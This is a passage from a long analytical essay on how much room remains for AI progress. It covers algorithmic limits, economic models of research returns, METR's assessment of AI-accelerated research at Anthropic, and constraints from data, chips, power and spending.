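The gain has no practical use so far. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before the algorithm's proven running time beats that of the best older methods. Even after improvements, and for an easier case with as many conditions as variables, the problem must have about 2^420 conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can beat the older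 methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, so a usable version would need a different kind of method.

The refutation of ETH affected other supposed limits differently. Cluster Editing asks for the fewest link changes that would split a network into separate, fully connected groups. ETH implied that a certain speed-up for this problem was impossible, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) then achieved it. Problems whose solution must be connected do not obviously benefit. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that a natural translation of these problems into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n cancels the saving.

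Many limits also survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, 2026) re-derived them from an older hypothesis that still rules out, for example, a running time of 2^(n^0.99) for 3-SAT. Zhou (*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, 2026) recovered the limit for edit distance from a new assumption. Algorithms for edit distance may therefore be near their limit after all, but the argument depends on Zhou's assumption, which is unproved.

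Proofs of computational limits that need no unproven assumption are very rare. Chukhin (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that nobody has proved that any problem in the large class called NP needs a circuit whose size grows faster than in proportion to the input. Researchers can prove strong limits only for restricted kinds of methods. A proof that AI training is close to its limit is therefore unlikely even if it is close, so the lack of one is not evidence that much room remains.

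### Gains that happen once

Some improvements can't be repeated. Adopting Chinchilla's balance between model size and data gave a 3.7-fold gain, but once developers have found the best balance, they can't gain more this way unless a new method changes that balance. Removing duplicate pages from a dataset is also a one-time improvement. A measured rate of progress that includes many such gains will overstate later progress unless researchers keep finding new ones.

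It would take about 21 gains of 3.7-fold each to cover Forethought's 12 factors of ten. The algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied averaged only 1.44 improvements each after the first method. But training a language model combines many problems, including choosing text, adjusting parameters and designing the network, so there are more places to look for improvements than in a single family.

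Other gains grow with the size of the training run. Suppose a single new method raises the exponent for compute from 0.178, the corrected Chinchilla value, to 0.20. Halving the reducible loss then takes 32 times as much compute instead of 49. The method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 for the first halving, 3.6 after three halvings and 8.5 after five.

Better data can keep bringing gains, but developers have to pay new experts for each skill. Dwarkesh describes how they pay at least hundreds of experts per skill, from polishing Word files to drafting securities filings, to write examples and marking guides. A method that learned as efficiently as a person would reduce the cost of every later skill. The gap with human learning therefore matters, even though nobody knows how to close it.

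A more efficient algorithm can be possible for decades before anyone finds it. Faster algorithms for 3-SAT were possible, but 27 years passed between the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which ruled them out, and its refutation. Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted the hypothesis and told AFP, in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that he felt vindicated, but his doubts had not led him to the algorithm.

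A discovery may also save less computation in practice than in theory. Chukhin reports that the first algorithm to break the supposed n^2 limit for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, it saves less than 2%, before counting any extra work in each step. Such cases seem to be exceptions among established algorithms. In the 65% of algorithm families where Sherry and Thompson could count the actual steps, the savings nearly matched the theoretical ones.

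## Whether research itself is getting harder

Large savings may still be possible but take more and more work to find. Economists have studied this pattern in other industries, where steady progress has usually required ever more researchers. In AI, the systems being developed can also do some of the research, so each improvement could speed up the next even as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

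### A model of research

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and S be research effort, such as the total hours researchers work. Economists often describe progress with this formula:

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ reflects the penalty for working in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but makes progress only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast once efficiency has doubled.

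For growth to stay steady, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort then supports r = λ/β doublings of efficiency, where r is the returns to research. If growth has been steady for a long time, r is the number of times efficiency has doubled divided by the number of times research effort has doubled.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues applied this accounting to many industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher contributes. In every case they examined, research effort was rising while productivity fell. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Corn and soybean yields rose by 1% to 2% a year, while research into raising them grew much faster.

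Research productivity can fall even when r is high. Chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, which gives an r of about 5. For the whole American economy, one version of the calculation gives a β of 2.5, which means an r of 0.4. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but each doubling of research effort brought more than ten times as many doublings of output in chips as in the whole economy.

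### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and better methods make them cheaper to run as well as to train. Doubling efficiency then lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers, so S is proportional to A. Replacing S with A in the formula gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

As A rises, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, the threshold is r = 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the result when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

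| Doubling of efficiency | Time if r = 0.8 | Time if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First, from 1 to 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second, from 2 to 4 | 14.3 months | 9.8 months |
| Third, from 4 to 8 | 17.0 months | 8.1 months |
| Tenth, from 512 to 1,024 | 57 months | 2.0 months |

With an r of 0.8, AI keeps improving itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With an r of 1.4, the doublings speed up, and the formula predicts infinitely many of them in about five and a half years. That is impossible, so something the formula omits, such as the limits of software or a shortage of some other input, would have to stop the acceleration. A λ below 1 would bring the times in both columns closer to 12 months without changing the value of r above which doublings speed up.

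### Estimates of r for software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares statistical methods for measuring the returns to research, r, and applies them to cases ranging from the productivity of whole economies to software. It estimates r at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test proposed changes in public. Its estimates for other kinds of software, such as computer vision, are mostly above 1 but very uncertain. One review of economic studies cited in the paper found that a larger stock of knowledge makes new ideas only slightly harder to find. Another found that adding research inputs brings strongly diminishing returns, probably because researchers get in each other's way.

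For language models, a rough calculation can give a value of r above or below 1, because published estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient vary widely and nobody outside the companies knows how fast their research effort has grown. The next table combines three of those estimates with two guesses about the growth in research effort.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort doubled each year | r if effort tripled each year |
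|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5.3-fold (top of Ho and colleagues' range) | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The estimate of r also depends on what counts as effort. If a developer's chips for experiments multiplied faster than its staff, measuring effort by staff alone makes r look too high, because some of the gains came from the chips. The estimate could also be too low, because better algorithms can make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run, so S might rise faster than A.

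Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought weighed this kind of evidence in 2025. Their central guess for r was 1.2 at the point where AI can do all of AI research, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they assumed that r would fall as software approached its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that, once AI could do all of AI research, it would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. The range for r is wide, so these probabilities are informed judgements rather than measurements.

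### Whether experiments hold research back

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that even if a team can write code and fix bugs in hours instead of days, it still has to wait for cluster time, power and clean data to test whether an idea works. Faster labour then mostly increases demand for hardware.

The model can include this objection. Suppose research effort is S = √(L × K), where L is labour and K is the computing available for experiments. If AI doubles L every time efficiency doubles while K stays fixed, S rises only 1.4-fold each time. In the growth formula, λ − β becomes λ/2 − β, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. Davidson and Houlden's central guess for r is 1.2, far below that threshold.

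One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on models of that ability. K then effectively grows with A, and the threshold for r returns to 1. This argument holds as long as small experiments are informative. But the Transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the size of the training run, and a small test would have missed most of it. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models, the compute saved goes into larger experiments instead of more of them.

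Another reply is that labour can replace some of the computing. Researchers with more time to think can choose experiments more carefully, design smaller ones and stop failing runs early. The formula with the square root already includes this effect, because in the formula enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. But if each discovery requires a fixed number of experiments, and each experiment takes a day to set up and another to run, even instant setup would only double the speed of research.

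In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily labour can replace computing in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing were good substitutes. When they accounted for frontier experiments growing with the size of the leading models, the two became complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. Both models are plausible descriptions of how research works, and data from four companies were not enough to determine which is right.

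### Research as a search

In 1997, the economist Samuel Kortum proposed an explanation for why ideas get harder to find. In his model, each new idea is a random draw from all possible techniques, and researchers adopt it only if it beats the best one so far. If all ideas come from the same distribution, the thousandth has one chance in a thousand of being the best yet. Improvements therefore become rarer even if researchers are as clever and hardworking as before.

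The progress from continued searching depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how common exceptionally good ideas are. For three cases, the table gives the quality that one idea in n exceeds, which is roughly the quality of the best idea after n attempts.

| Ideas tried | Heavy tail | Thin tail | Fixed limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 6.9 | 9.99 |
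| 10,000 | 100 | 9.2 | 9.999 |

With the heavy tail, the share of ideas better than x is 1/x², and each tenfold increase in ideas improves the best one 3.2-fold. This matches the economists' formula with a constant r of 0.5. More generally, if the share is x^(−k), r is 1/k. Kortum showed that steady growth from steadily increasing research requires a tail of this kind. With the thin tail, the share is e^(−x), and each tenfold increase in ideas adds 2.3 points to the best one, a shrinking proportion of its value, so measured r would fall over time. With a fixed limit, the first ten ideas bring most of the gain.

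An estimate of r from past research is therefore reliable for the future only if the distribution of untried ideas has the same kind of tail, which nobody can observe directly. A new field of research can also replace that distribution with a better one, as happened when developers began to train models to reason.

So far, AI seems to help mainly by making ideas quicker to try. In 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), an Anthropic researcher describes finding very promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) mentions another researcher who said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With the heavy-tailed distribution in the table, ten times as many attempts would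 improve the best result about threefold if the additional ideas were as good as the old ones.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence about AI's effect on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data, including unreleased models' test scores, pretraining and RL efficiency, training compute, and headcount. They did not try out the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

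Most of the METR team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The main evidence METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). As Brinsa explains, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty varies, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

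The estimate also depends on unreleased models. thezvi notes that with released models alone, the scores could equally well reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in speed. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models.

Toby Ord thinks the single jump explains part of the result. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and 80,000 Hours reports that Ord calculated progress was only about 1.4 times as fast once the fit allows for this. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were only the evidence Anthropic let METR publish, and that METR's other evidence had made it more confident. His reply is reasonable, but readers cannot check the unpublished evidence.

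When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was again 1.4 times, which raises a separate doubt. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case its old rate was unusually slow, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than theirs. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to weaken it, but was convinced. Anthropic's pretraining loss, which METR's index does not use, has also been falling faster than in the company's early years.

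METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It subjectively estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. The speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which suggests that AI contributed to it. But better models and faster research would appear together whichever came first.

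### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the overall pace would take far more than doubling researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two to four without faster growth in compute, methods have to contribute three. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

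Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, as in the square-root formula, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so going two to three times as fast takes about four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the same labour achieves less over time. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. This helps more than having ten times as many staff, because it avoids the losses from working in parallel.

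The speedup from a one-time boost in research effort fades unless ideas get harder to find very slowly. Suppose efficiency had been tripling each year with λ and β both equal to 1, and AI then doubled research effort overnight but never improved again. The pace of progress would double at first, but a year later it would be only 1.2 times the old pace. With a β of 0.2, the value for chips, it would still be about 1.7 times the old pace. If Anthropic kept up a doubled pace for a whole year, AI's contribution probably grew during that year, as METR also concluded.

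Anthropic had assumed that a much larger productivity uplift was needed to speed up progress. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research expects such an uplift to much more than double progress. In Cotra's calculation, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, doubling progress would require a 40-fold uplift only if computing accounted for about 70% to 75% of research and labour for the rest. The disagreement is largely the earlier one about how much research depends on experiments.

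Direct measurements of the uplift are poor. Anthropic's staff estimated in October that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's tenfold figure, but it comes from informal emoji polls, and METR treats it as very weak evidence. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents.

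Experiments outside the companies give reason to be cautious about what people report. In early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower on average. A later experiment suggested that tools from late 2025 made some of the same developers about 18% faster, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The true gain may have been larger, because developers who benefited most were less willing to take part or left out the tasks where AI helped them most. Neither experiment tested the internal models that Anthropic's researchers were using in October 2026.

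### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

METR looked for limits that might stop Anthropic's progress within the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. For experiments, this counts against O'Shei's objection in the short run, since a shortage of compute had evidently not prevented a large speed-up. METR is not confident in its finding, however, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

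METR also reports no strongly diminishing returns. This is compatible with Cotra's estimate that a tenfold increase in effective labour only doubles the pace, because METR was looking for signs that progress would slow down, and progress can speed up despite poor returns to labour if AI makes labour abundant quickly enough. The important comparison is between how much labour each improvement in AI adds and how much harder it makes the next one. METR's public report doesn't contain the data to calculate this, and a doubled pace is compatible with an r above or below 1. Even with an r below 1, AI could speed up research for some time by taking over tasks from people, but that source of acceleration would end once AI did all of the research.

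AI is still some way from that point. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though they described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon. According to 80,000 Hours, early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. OpenAI also attributes only the smaller part of its 2026 gains to automated research.

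All of METR's estimates concern tasks with clear instructions and easily graded results. If progress on such tasks has sped up more than progress on open-ended work, the estimates exaggerate the overall acceleration. Choosing which experiment to run next is open-ended work, so this limitation matters directly when judging the prospects for automated research. The index could also understate progress. METR notes that the rise in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems, and that scores on many of Anthropic's tests are close to the maximum.

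### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r. METR says the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have ended the disagreement.

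Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied on the day of publication, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much." He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR is worried about.

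This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic's earlier public statements show why outside checks matter. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version of the same document, and METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. After METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had reached its own threshold of two years of progress in one, based on both its current pace and the models it expects to build next.

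## Whether data, chips and power will run out first

Progress can slow because extra input brings smaller gains, or because developers cannot get more of the input. To show that gains are shrinking faster than expected, a researcher has to add compute or data to a fixed method and find less improvement than the trend predicts. Evidence of a shortage comes from prices and from quantities such as chips delivered and power connected. A shortage ends when supply recovers, but gains that have levelled off stay that way until someone changes the method.

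A shortage of GPUs seems the more likely reason for OpenAI's long standstill in pretraining loss. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern of earlier generations, its pretraining would have taken about 10^27 operations and used around half of those GPUs for three months, when OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments.

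Companies can also choose to stop training larger models. PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* that OpenAI has put its largest planned training run on hold for safety reasons. A chart of released models would look just as flat after such a pause as after a shortage of data, chips or power.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how the AI boom began with large existing supplies, including vast amounts of digital text and factories making close to 100 million graphics chips a year. Developers can use up the existing text much faster than people write more. Chips won't run out in the same way because factories keep making them, but developers' computing power may eventually grow only as fast as the chip industry can expand.

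### How much text is left

In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that public human-written text could support about 300 trillion tokens of training, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excluded low-quality text and allowed for training on the rest several times. They expected training datasets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more than the compute-optimal amount of text. The first version of the study, from 2022, had predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026.

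December 2026 is early in the forecast period. The leading developers do not publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders cannot tell how much text remains unused. If the largest datasets contain hundreds of trillions of tokens, as Dwarkesh Patel believes, they are already near the central estimate. But the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.90 to 0.76 in just over a year and a half, so a shortage of text has not stopped pretraining from improving.

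At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens could support a training run of 2.7 × 10^28 operations. This figure comes from the rule C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With k tokens per parameter, the rule becomes C ≈ 6D²/k. Because compute grows with the square of the data, a run with ten times the compute needs only about three times the text.

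Mixture-of-experts models need more training text than dense models for each active parameter, meaning each parameter used to process a given token. In a comment on the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 and its successors on about 60 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for only 9 × 10^27 training operations.

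If developers ran out of new text, adding compute would eventually stop reducing a model's loss by much, because about half of the reducible loss comes from limited data and would remain even if the model were infinitely large.

### Repeating, rewriting and buying data

The simplest way to stretch a dataset is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the returns in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using about 400 training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. In their fitted formula, U tokens of text repeated R times after the first pass are worth

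U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

tokens of new text. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original dataset, 16 passes are worth 10.6 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. The first few repeats are therefore almost as good as new text, but the returns then fall towards zero. These models were small, and larger ones memorise text more easily, so they may benefit from fewer passes.

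Developers can also have a model rewrite the text. Moonshot tested this for Kimi K2 in 2025 by training on encyclopedia-style text and then asking short factual questions. After ten passes over the original text, the model answered 23.8% correctly. After one pass over each of ten different rewrites, it answered 28.9% correctly, a modest gain from text that added no new facts.

A larger study by Kang and colleagues, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), found that rewritten text alone was no better than ordinary web text. A mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast when the data budget was large. Models trained only on the output of earlier models can lose rare information with each generation, which is one reason to keep human text in the mixture. Synthetic data also takes compute to produce, so using it to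 ease a text shortage increases demand for chips.

Paid experts can supply data the web lacks, such as worked examples of professional tasks. The best-known measurement of the value of paid human data dates from 2022, when OpenAI used demonstrations and ratings from about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. That result concerns following instructions, and developers have published little about the returns from the more expensive expert data they buy now.

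Experts cannot replace the web as a source of bulk text. Writing 1,000 words an hour, they would need about 750 million hours to produce a trillion tokens. At $100 an hour, that would cost $75 billion and add only a third of a percent to the 300 trillion tokens. Expert data is better suited to the later stages of training, where a small amount can teach a specific skill.

### How fast training runs are growing

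According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% range of 4- to 6-fold). However, the largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Another 17 months of fivefold annual growth would have produced a run of about 5 × 10^27. Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025, so the trend may have slowed without outsiders being able to tell.

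Part of the past growth came from training for longer, which also has a limit. If a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, a run lasting T years has to start T years before that date, with the chips and methods available at the start. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the run's effective compute is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same price. This makes g about 1.40 and the best length about 8.6 months. A developer planning a longer run would get a better model by starting later with better technology.

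Training times have grown 1.4-fold a year and will probably reach this limit around May 2027, though the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

### Chips, power and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

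The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

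The cost of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests there is already a shortage. Still, Epoch AI sees no reason to expect growth to stop abruptly when the developers' share stops rising. Even if yearly spending on chips stayed flat, the number in use would keep growing for years, and each new generation would be more efficient.

Power limits how quickly developers can start using new chips. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, so capacity roughly tripled each year. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than before.

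A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so the largest sites of the near future are already known. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a standard unit. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Backlist's collection of Epoch AI posts, includes a forecast that no site will be much larger until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

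The next table compares these sites with the supply of text, on the assumption that each chip runs at 40% of its maximum of 10^15 operations a second and that the developer uses all the compute for pretraining.

| Training run | Operations | Text at 20 tokens per parameter | Text at 60 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 18 trillion tokens | 32 trillion |
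| A run as large as Grok 4's | 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 71 trillion |
| 90 days on all of Colossus 2 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 125 trillion | 215 trillion |
| 90 days on all of Hyperion in 2028 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 195 trillion | 340 trillion |

If 300 trillion tokens of text are available, chips would probably limit training more than text until about 2028, especially since no company is likely to devote its largest site to a single run for three months. If only 100 trillion are available, the low end of the 2024 estimate, there would already be too little text for a full run on Colossus 2. Developers can also link several sites for one run, which would make them reach the limit on text sooner.

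Memory mainly limits the size of the model a company can offer customers. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 5 terabytes. A standard server with eight H100s has only 0.64 terabytes of fast memory, while a rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips has about 14. OpenAI therefore had to wait for new servers before it could offer very large models.

### What Anthropic's small training runs imply

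In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. Sam McCandlish said that these included models that had advanced the frontier (凤凰网) and that the figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN). Anthropic may have chosen that figure because laws in California and New York use it as a threshold for regulating frontier models.

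Nesov names Claude Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 as exceptions that may have used more than 10^26 operations, and guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. Willison (2025) quotes a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, about what Anthropic told him in early 2025. According to the note, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger. If Nesov is right, the company did build bigger models, but most of its releases stayed below 10^26 operations.

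A training run of 10^26 operations is small for a company of Anthropic's size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had computing power equal to 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. At 40% of maximum speed, that many H100s could complete the run in about two and a half days. Ninety days on Colossus 2 would provide 47 times as much compute as the run needs, which under the corrected Chinchilla law would roughly halve the reducible loss without any improvement in methods. There is therefore enough hardware for at least one large step in scale beyond most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

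That step may not be worth taking. A company that leaves room to scale may have decided that its chips earn more by serving customers or testing ideas, and that would fit with steep diminishing returns to larger runs. Kaplan offers a more optimistic explanation, that algorithms have improved quickly enough to account for most of the growth in ability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, even if nothing limited the pace of its research.

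He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The compute figure for a final training run excludes what was used on failed experiments and on any larger model that served as a teacher. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its R&D compute for research and experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic's figure therefore shows that a frontier model doesn't need an enormous final run, but it doesn't show that a company with few chips could have developed one.

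### If compute stopped growing

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, close to their long-run rates, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Compute contributes 0.70 orders of magnitude and efficiency 0.48, so about 60% of the growth in orders of magnitude disappears if compute stops growing.

| Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Orders of magnitude | Growth lost |
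|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 1.18 | |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 7.5-fold | 0.88 | 26% |
| No growth | 3-fold | 3-fold | 0.48 | 59% |
| No growth | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.24 | 80% |
| No growth | No growth | No growth | 0 | 100% |

The second row is closest to the case where the leading developers' compute grows only as fast as chip sales. The fourth assumes that efficiency improves half as fast on a logarithmic scale because compute for experiments has also stopped growing. Improvement would eventually slow by that much if experiments and researchers' labour had grown at the same rate and contributed equally to finding better methods. The slowdown would be gradual, because the existing chips would still allow as many experiments as before, and progress would slow only as new ideas became harder to find.

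The 60% also depends on how fast efficiency improves. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is twofold to sixfold a year. A halt in compute growth would remove 70% of the total at the low end of that range and 47% at the high end. A limit on the size of individual runs would slow progress less than a limit on the number of chips, because developers could use the spare chips to test more ideas. But limiting run size would also end the gains from methods, such as the Transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the run.

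## Whether the remaining upside justifies the spending

Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and a common defence of this is that the technology could still become far better. As a case for further spending, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI can still improve a great deal.
2. Further spending will bring about that improvement.
3. The improvement will be worth more than it costs.
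4. The companies and investors who pay will receive enough of that value.

In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, describes a loop that would make the last three true together. She says better models lead to better products, which bring more demand and usage, and OpenAI uses what it learns from them to improve its systems again.

There is good evidence that AI can still improve. Pretraining loss was still falling at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026, and no measurement shows that a limit is near, although estimates of how much improvement remains are speculative.

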